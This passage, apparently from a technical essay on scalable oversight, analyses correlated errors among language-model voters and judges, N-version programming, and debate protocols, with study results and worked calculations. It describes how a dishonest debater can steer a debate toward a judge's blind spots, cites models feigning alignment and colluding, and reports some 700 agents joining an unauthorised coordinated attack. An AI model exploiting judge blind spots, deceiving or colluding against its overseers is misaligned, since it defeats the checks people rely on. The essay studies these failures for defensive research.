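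Their procedure generates n candidates for the next step and asks a critic to judge each of them m times, removing any candidate that the critic rejects. A comparator then judges each remaining pair r times, and the candidate that wins the most pairs becomes the next step. Let c be the probability that one critic call rejects a bad step, and ½ + σ the probability that one comparison prefers a good step to a bad one. If repeated calls are independent and the critic never rejects a good step, the probability of failure at one step is at most

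P(no good candidate) + n²(1 − c)^m · e^(−2rσ²).

The first term is the proposal error and the second is the selection error. Over L steps, the total failure probability is at most L times the largest value of this bound, even if the steps don't fail independently.

Selection again needs only a small advantage over chance, but the smaller the advantage, the more comparisons it takes. Take a task with 100 steps in which half of all candidates are good. With 15 candidates per step, the chance that all of them are bad at a given step is about 0.003 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent without critics, the bound requires about 750 comparisons per pair if each comparison is right 60 per cent of the time, and 47 if each is right 90 per cent of the time.

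Generating more candidates doesn't make good ones easier to recognise. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with an example much like Christiano's, which has 99 good answers and one bad one. In their example, a selector with no information about which answer is bad can't do better than chance on every version of the problem. More candidates also can't remove blind spots, which are cases where the model has no chance of producing a good step. If blind spots affect 0.1 per cent of steps, the proposal error can't fall below 0.1 per cent.

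The researchers measured both errors on finished answers. For each task, they compared a single attempt, the system's choice among several attempts, and the choice of a perfect selector, which always finds a correct attempt if there is one.

| Task | One attempt | System's choice | Perfect selector | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
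| Competition mathematics (MATH, levels 4–5) | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| Formal proofs (miniF2F-hard) | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

The software results come from eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, at each of 500 tasks. Proposal errors caused 89 per cent of the remaining failures, so better judging would help little. More attempts by the same model would also help little, because doubling the number raised the perfect selector's score only from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent. The result for formal proofs is uncertain, because a difference as large as the one observed could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.064).

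Each mathematics problem has one checkable final answer. A software bug can have many correct fixes and a theorem many correct proofs, but hidden tests or a proof checker determine whether a solution is accepted. None of these tasks supplied a single correct answer for each intermediate step. Sunkaraneni and colleagues note that their experiments mostly test selection among finished answers, so the bound for long sequences remains largely untested.

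Repeated comparisons also reduced errors less than would be expected if the votes were independent. On the software tasks, one comparison per pair gave a success rate of 75.5 per cent at $0.97 per task. Three comparisons gave 76.2 per cent at $1.10, and further judging brought little improvement.

Better information helped more in another test, which used attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers kept the attempts fixed and gave the comparator access to the code repository. Its accuracy in comparing right solutions with wrong ones rose from 54 to 59 per cent, and the system achieved 40 per cent of the possible gain, up from 24 per cent. In a different case, the comparator's preferences were misaligned with correctness, and the attempts it chose were worse than a single unselected attempt.

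## Mistakes that copies and judges share

Voting and repeated checks remove errors that vary from one attempt to the next. But if a question misleads every copy of a model in the same way, another vote only repeats the mistake. How much shared errors reduce reliability depends on how the copies share them, and two simple statistical models of this give very different results.

### Common causes and difficult questions

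In the common-cause model, a shared cause makes every copy fail at once with probability γ. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with probability η. If η is below one half, adding votes removes more of the independent errors, but it cannot bring the final error rate below γ. Radiation bursts limit quantum codes in the same way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a milder version, in which a shared failure only raises each copy's error rate. If the raised rate is still below one half, enough votes can overcome the shared failure.

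In the question-difficulty model, each question has its own error rate, and copies err independently on any given question. As more copies vote, the majority's error rate on a question approaches 0 if the question's own error rate is below one half, and 1 if it is above one half. Suppose 30 per cent of questions have an error rate of 0.6 and the rest a rate of about 0.029. A single judge errs on about 20 per cent of all questions (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.029). A majority vote of many copies gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so it errs on 30 per cent.

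The table compares three kinds of judges, each wrong 20 per cent of the time when voting alone. In the common-cause column, γ is 10 per cent and η is 11.1 per cent.

| Votes | Independent errors | Common cause | Question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 25.4% |
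| 101 | almost 0% | 10.0% | 29.4% |

The judges in the last column average 80 per cent accuracy, but the one-half rule applies to each question separately. Aksu proves a theorem that covers both models: the error of a very large majority equals the probability that the shared factor pushes the voters' accuracy below one half.

Researchers often summarise shared errors by the average correlation ρ between the errors of two voters. In terms of how much the vote share fluctuates, n correlated voters are worth

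n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. But this number doesn't determine whether voting helps. The correlation is 0.44 in the common-cause column and 0.43 in the question-difficulty column, so a large panel is worth about 2.3 independent voters in both. Voting nevertheless halves the error in one case and raises it by half in the other.

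In a tree of questions, the floor applies to every question. Suppose shared failures affect 0.2 per cent of questions, independently from question to question, and any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. With a thousand subquestions and unlimited voters on each, the final answer is still wrong 86 per cent of the time.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem, because running a program three times doesn't protect against a bug in it. In N-version programming, several programmers write separate programs from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The expected benefit depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

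*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million.

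The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 tests with shared failures, which is about a hundred standard deviations below the actual number.

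Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided about twice, but they coincided 325 times. Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

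Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake, as in the question-difficulty model. They also suggest that testing may remove unique faults more easily than shared ones.

Redundancy would still have helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average program failed on about 702 tests in a million, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed together on about 37. This is a nineteenfold improvement, but independence would have reduced the number to about one. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they caution that their result may not extend to other applications. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making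 inaccurate statements about it.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot confirm independence by testing when the required reliability is very high. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both would fail together once in ten billion runs, and checking that figure would take tens of billions of runs.

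### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

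These figures show that wrong votes tend to concentrate on one answer, but not how often models are wrong on the same questions, which also matters for a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives evidence on both. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent.

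Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges err on the same items. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. If the judges had kept the same error rates but erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

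All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong. This pattern fits the question-difficulty model. But the items that people disagreed about explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voting, so models seem to share mistakes that human disagreement doesn't explain. Kohli found similar results on two other language tasks and when judges compared pairs of answers. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using other standard methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

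Two studies from 2025 found that shared errors grow with capability. In Kim and colleagues' HELM data, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both erred. Their regression gives about 74 per cent for two models one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree, c_obs, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

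CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The similarity score is 0 if the models agree no more than independent ones would and 1 if they always agree. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Better models can still make fewer shared errors in total. If a model errs on 40 per cent of questions and shares half of those errors with another model, both err on the same 20 per cent of questions. If a stronger model errs on 10 per cent and shares four fifths of those errors, both err on only 8 per cent. Voting can then reach a lower error rate, but it removes a smaller share of the stronger model's errors.

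### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Shared errors also weaken checks, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose that a model and a judge each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and that the judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. If their errors are independent, 98 per cent of accepted answers are right. Suppose instead that the judge is wrong on half of the questions the model gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. Then 92 per cent of accepted answers are right, and the share that are wrong is about four times as high.

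Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture as the judge. Judges also underestimate stronger models, because they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong themselves.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge open-ended answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good judges resemble good models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate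 on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 against 41 per cent).

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models improved more when they differed more from the weaker ones. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that making a judge less similar to the model it judges would make it fairer.

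### Copies that talk to each other

Discussion can help a group reach agreement, which Christiano's approval vote needs when there are many good proposals, but it can also spread mistakes. Suppose that three copies answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently. They disagree in 27 per cent of cases, and a vote settles 90 per cent of these disagreements correctly. Discussion before the vote helps only if it settles more of them correctly. It might, since one copy with a good argument can persuade two that are wrong. But a persuasive mistake can spread the same way, and further votes can't correct it once everyone agrees.

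*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares a group with correlated errors to an echo chamber and recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of only counting them. That requires a judge that can recognise a bad argument, but in the GPT-4.1 experiment described earlier, many agents repeated a malicious agent's misinformation.

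Copies can also start communicating when nobody intended them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to METR's figures, as reported in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, developers had intended about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but some 700 joined the attack. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 10 per cent, about 120 would have taken part, and 700 would have been practically impossible. A single incident can't show how often such failures occur, but this one is strong evidence that communicating agents don't fail independently. More than half the agents joined, so a majority vote among them would have offered little protection.

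### Inputs that mislead every copy

Christiano's scheme treats a failure as a random event that could happen on any input. A commenter on his reliability post instead expected particular inputs to cause failures, and argued that the scheme would increase the failure rate on inputs where an agent usually fails. If the agents received only inputs simple enough that they always behaved well, the commenter did not see why there would be any failure probability left to reduce.

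The objection is correct for questions that a model gets wrong more than half the time. But language models also make random errors, which voting can remove. In the Towers of Hanoi trials, for example, no step was wrong in both runs.

Christiano proposed security amplification to deal with inputs that mislead every copy of an agent. It means combining agents into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them. In his example, a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage a project would also persuade ten copies of that person. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a harmful input, because an attacker would search for one.

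His main idea is to divide the input so that no agent sees all of it:

1. Define the complexity of a question as −log μ, where μ is the probability that a well-meaning person would produce that question when asked for one at random. Unusual questions are therefore more complex.
2. Suppose that the simplest input that misleads a single agent has complexity k_A, and that the group can break every question down into pieces less complex than k_A. Each piece is then safe.
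3. If the group as a whole also behaves well whenever its members do, an attack on it has to be more complex than k_A. Building groups out of groups could raise the required complexity further.

Christiano imagines an agent that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If each copy of the agent sees only one word and answers questions about it, the copies together may understand a sentence containing the phrase without any of them reading the phrase. Copies might still produce the phrase while reasoning, so he suggests that they vary their wording at random. An attacker then can't be sure that the phrase will appear.

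Random variation could turn a shared failure into one that voting can correct. If an input that would otherwise mislead every copy instead has a 20 per cent chance of misleading each one, independently, a majority vote of nine copies would fail only about 2 per cent of the time.

Agents may be unable to work on such small pieces. Christiano acknowledges that a translator who never sees the whole sentence will translate worse, and that repeated division could eventually remove all of the group's knowledge of French. He added a note to his original proposal saying that this way of dividing inputs can't work on its own.

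Christiano was fairly confident that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but did not have the same confidence about 10³⁰. A full-time worker trying one question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so 100 million would take one worker about 500 years. Christiano thought deliberately searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times faster.

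### Making errors less alike

Kohli's seven model families shared most of their errors, which limits the most obvious remedy, using different models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in how models were made help predict which ones fail together. This could help designers choose a panel.

Designers should also avoid counting near-copies as separate voters. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, proposes that each family first vote internally and then cast one vote. Suppose a panel has five identical models from one family and one model from each of two others, and each family is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time. The large family decides every ordinary vote, so the panel is also wrong 20 per cent of the time. With one vote per family, the panel's error rate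 falls to 10.4 per cent. The benefit disappears if all families are the same size.

Giving copies of one model different instructions seems to help less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different reasoning strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, to different attempts at competition mathematics problems. This did not improve the results.

Different information is more promising, because it can bring the error rate on hard questions below one half. In the question-difficulty example, suppose access to a reliable source reduces the error rate on hard questions from 0.6 to 0.4. A single judge's error falls only from 20 to 14 per cent, but the error of a 25-judge majority falls from 25.4 to 4.6 per cent, and larger panels bring it close to zero. The evidence for this remedy is still limited. In the test with Qwen3.6-27B described earlier, access to the code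 repository made the comparator only slightly more accurate.

Where shared errors remain, designers can change how many approvals an answer needs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In the model, the best number of approvals depends on those errors and on whether accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one. But in this model too, some error remains however large the committee is.

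### Alignment techniques that fail together

Developers can also combine different safety techniques, so that one still works when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but the risk remains 10 per cent if they always fail together.

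One study compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems, or models that only pretend to be aligned. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's answers shared almost all of their weaknesses. Developers can easily add these three techniques to current training, and all three rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to models that behave well in training but generalise in dangerous ways.

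Dung and Mai found that debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, complement each other well. Debate may expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering doesn't depend on a judge and isn't vulnerable to collusion. But both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They record mainly whether a condition threatens a technique, not how likely it is to cause failure, so their results can't provide a value for γ. Some entries in their summary table are also debatable. They rate iterated amplification there as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

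## How much judge error debate can tolerate

A question that misleads every copy of a model harms a vote among those copies only if it happens to come up. In debate, a dishonest debater has a reason to look for such questions, because it can win by steering the argument towards a statement the judge will get wrong.

In recursive debate, one debater, Alice, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims that support it, and her opponent, Bob, picks one to dispute. Alice then breaks that claim down, and they repeat this until the judge can decide the disputed claim directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns a wrong value, Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a single step that calls a library. The judge then only has to check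 which version of the library is in use.

The possible debates about a question form a tree, but each debate follows only one path from the root to a leaf, so the judge decides very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of size s can answer a question, a judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits of a debate about it. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. If a judge misread each bit 0.1 per cent of the time, the judge would misread at least one bit in only about 2.3 per cent of debates. But this figure assumes that the debaters can't influence which bits the judge misreads.

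### Searching the tree for the judge's mistakes

A simple calculation, not taken from the debate literature, illustrates how much the debaters' choice of path matters. Suppose a dishonest and an honest debater take turns, choosing between two options each time, and the honest debater moves last. After d pairs of turns, the tree has 4^d leaves. The judge errs on each leaf independently with probability ε, and both debaters know which leaves the judge would get wrong.

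Suppose first that the honest debater has only one good reply at each turn. If they always choose it, the dishonest debater can still reach 2^d different leaves, and needs the judge to err on only one of them. The probability of failure is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε)^(2^d).

If the judge's error rate ε is 0.1 per cent and the debate runs for ten pairs of turns, the chance that it ends in a judge error is 64 per cent. If the debaters chose their path at random, that chance would stay at 0.1 per cent.

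Now suppose that both replies are good at every turn. After any move by the dishonest debater, the honest debater loses only if both replies lead to failure, which has probability x² if each fails with probability x. The dishonest debater has two moves to choose from, so each pair of turns changes the error from x to

1 − (1 − x²)² = 2x² − x⁴.

Von Neumann's restoring stage with NAND gates has the same map, and its unstable fixed point is again about 0.618.

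| Pairs of turns | One good reply, ε = 0.1% | Two good replies, ε = 50% | Two good replies, ε = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 43.8% | 66.6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 34.6% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 64.1% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The error threshold is above one half because the honest debater moves last and can choose whichever of two statements the judge gets right. If the dishonest debater moves last, the threshold falls to 38.2 per cent.

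So a threshold exists here only if there are redundant good arguments. Even if a second good reply is available only in every other pair of turns, the debate can tolerate an error rate of about 15 per cent when the last pair has one good reply, and 28 per cent when it has two. With ten objections instead of two, and two good replies to each, the error after one pair is at most 10x², which gives a threshold of at least 10 per cent. With ten objections and only one good reply to each, the error grows about tenfold per pair.

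The judge's errors on the two replies also have to be independent. If the replies rest on the same evidence and the judge always misjudges both or neither, the second reply doesn't help.

### A judge who answers at random

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) studies judges whose answers vary at random. It assumes that each answer is an independent draw and that the debaters can predict how likely a human is to say yes. The protocol is doubly efficient because an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem takes, and humans make few judgements.

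In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's plan is to collect studies, discard those with clear flaws and analyse the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a human judgement. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the plan. For each human judgement, she states how likely a rater is to say yes. She might say that a rater would call a certain study flawed with probability 3/4.
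2. Each debater contributes a random number. The two numbers together determine which answer Alice uses, so that neither debater can control it.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. Human raters then answer that one question many times. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability, and Bob wins if it isn't. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the plan stands.

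If the plan would produce a yes at least two thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it would produce a yes at most one third of the time, an honest Bob keeps her chance of winning to at most 2/5. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

The number of human judgements debate needs depends on how sensitive the plan's result is to small changes in those judgements. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* calls a plan K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows in proportion to K², but doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the plan.

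Suppose a plan uses n judgements, all of which should be yes. If a single no changes the result, K is n. If a majority decides, K is only 2, however large n is. With 100 judgements, the first plan therefore needs about 2,500 times as many human answers as the second. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one challenge takes about 20 million answers even when K is 1, although a practical version could probably use far fewer.

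The protocol checks that Alice followed the plan but doesn't correct random errors, so the plan itself has to give the right result most of the time with fallible humans. A bias that shifts every answer by δ can shift the result by up to Kδ, where K measures how sensitive the plan is to such shifts. A plan that is right two thirds of the time is guaranteed to stay right more than half the time only if δ is at most 1/(6K). That limit is 8.3 per cent for the majority plan, whatever its length, and about 0.017 per cent for a plan that needs a thousand correct answers in a row. Longer plans therefore tolerate less error only if they are also more sensitive.

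Asking raters the same question repeatedly can't reveal that most of them are wrong about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong on some subset of questions.

### A judge who is wrong on unknown questions

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving proposed a protocol for this case. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, measured over some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob is allowed to decide where the errors are:

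1. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones the judge gets wrong.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
4. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise, the judge's answer counts.

If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. If the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions, those errors can't make her win with a false claim, because Bob could have marked the same questions himself.

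This is a much stricter test than random errors. Suppose that μ gives equal weight to every leaf of the tree with ten pairs of turns. If Alice has one good reply per turn, Bob can defeat her by marking a single leaf out of about a million. If she has two, he has to cover both of her replies in each pair, which takes 2^10, or 1,024, leaves. That is only 0.1 per cent of the leaves, whereas Alice could tolerate random errors on up to 61.8 per cent of them. The fraction Bob needs halves with every further pair of turns, so the tolerance shrinks with depth even when Alice always has two good replies.

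It can be even smaller if μ covers many unrelated topics. One commenter on the post considered a debate about whether a particular program ever stops. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could mark all of them.

Irving points out that choosing μ is itself a problem. People may rarely err on the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters may lead them to strange questions they mostly get wrong. Developers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they still have to assume the judge is right on most of them. It is also unclear how to measure ε when nobody knows the correct answers. Replies to the post suggest comparing the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams, or raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it slightly.

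A rule covering every possible question is too large for Bob to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would mark a question, and he returns to his saved state after each answer, so earlier questions can't influence him. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff marks too many. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to let him develop one during the debate.

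### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge if the honest debater can't find the false claim. Beth Barnes described this failure, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one interval does, but can't tell which. If he picks an interval with no factor, Alice can defend it honestly and win.

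In prover-estimator debate, the solution proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. At each level, Alice gains if Bob's estimates for the subclaims contradict his estimate for the claim above in the direction she predicted. At the bottom, the human judge's answer takes the place of Bob's estimates.

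Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't exploit on average, using not much more computing power than she has. However, the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so that number has to stay small.

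Bob could also assign low probabilities to the subclaims of an honest argument, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument to win. An argument is stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than t changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρt, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem uses ρ = ½, so each level has to at least halve the error. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims isn't stable, because it multiplies small errors by about ten.

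If stable arguments exist, Alice can answer every subclaim, and training reaches the intended equilibrium, she will answer more than a fraction 1 − 4t of questions correctly. Without stable arguments, the protocol is less useful because an honest Alice may lose, but it is no less safe because Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make an argument stable with a simplified version of von Neumann's triplication. They replace each human judgement with judgements on several independent pieces of evidence and take majority votes at every level. With enough extra votes, the judge can err on a constant share of the evidence, such as one third, however deep the argument is. But each level multiplies the evidence needed by more than three, so an argument with ten levels needs more than 59,049 independent pieces of evidence for each original judgement.

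This evidence also has to be independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If many pieces of evidence share a source, a majority vote may confirm a false claim, so a method intended to make the protocol more useful can make it unsafe.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Bob can either dispute a subclaim or object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and that Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false entry could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object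 that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number F, which is 4 in the example with two thirds of the papers. At each level, Bob has at least a 1/F chance of choosing a false subclaim, so over d levels he catches a lie with probability at least 1/F^d. With ten levels, he needs about a million debates to have a good chance of catching it. Searching the whole tree, with 99 papers at each point, would take about 10²⁰ checks. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can only ask for human judgements can find flaws with substantially fewer checks.

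The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If Alice has to win all million debates, a judge who wrongly rejected one true statement in a million would make an honest Alice lose more often than not. Because the number of debates grows as F^d, the tolerable error rate would shrink exponentially with depth unless the protocol corrected the judge's mistakes.

### Experiments with weak judges

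Experiments with language models have mostly tested a single exchange of arguments instead of a deep tree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a model a programming or logic task and asked a weaker model to judge whether its answer was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the model that had produced the answer argued for it without a critic.

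The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also measured how often judges checked the answer themselves, using a sample of correct verdicts on code and the full set on logic.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
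|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The two small changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the largest Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, though the gain was still statistically significant.

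*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an accompanying post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one success and one failure. In the first, a program had to build a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the program was wrong to accept a target of 3. The judge checked this and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic. In the second, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that wasn't in the code.

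The post says that debate helped when the judge was above a "capabilities threshold". The paper reports more specifically that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. A judge's ability to solve the tasks didn't predict whether debate helped. Five pairings are too few to establish either condition as a general rule.

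A minimum level of judge ability would differ from a fault-tolerance threshold, because more rounds of debate didn't help even the judges above it. The critic's first message provided almost all of the benefit, and later rebuttals had no measurable effect. Where debate helped, it raised judges to within 3 points of the critic's score, whereas a majority vote among independent voters can become more reliable than any of them.

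More checking can even make a judge worse. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds. The debaters had descriptions of these worlds. The judge did not, but it could ask another model whether the text supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions the judge could ask | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
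|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each result is based on 318 debates, except the 20-question result, which is based on only 39. If the true failure rate were 5 per cent, 39 debates would produce no failures about one time in seven.

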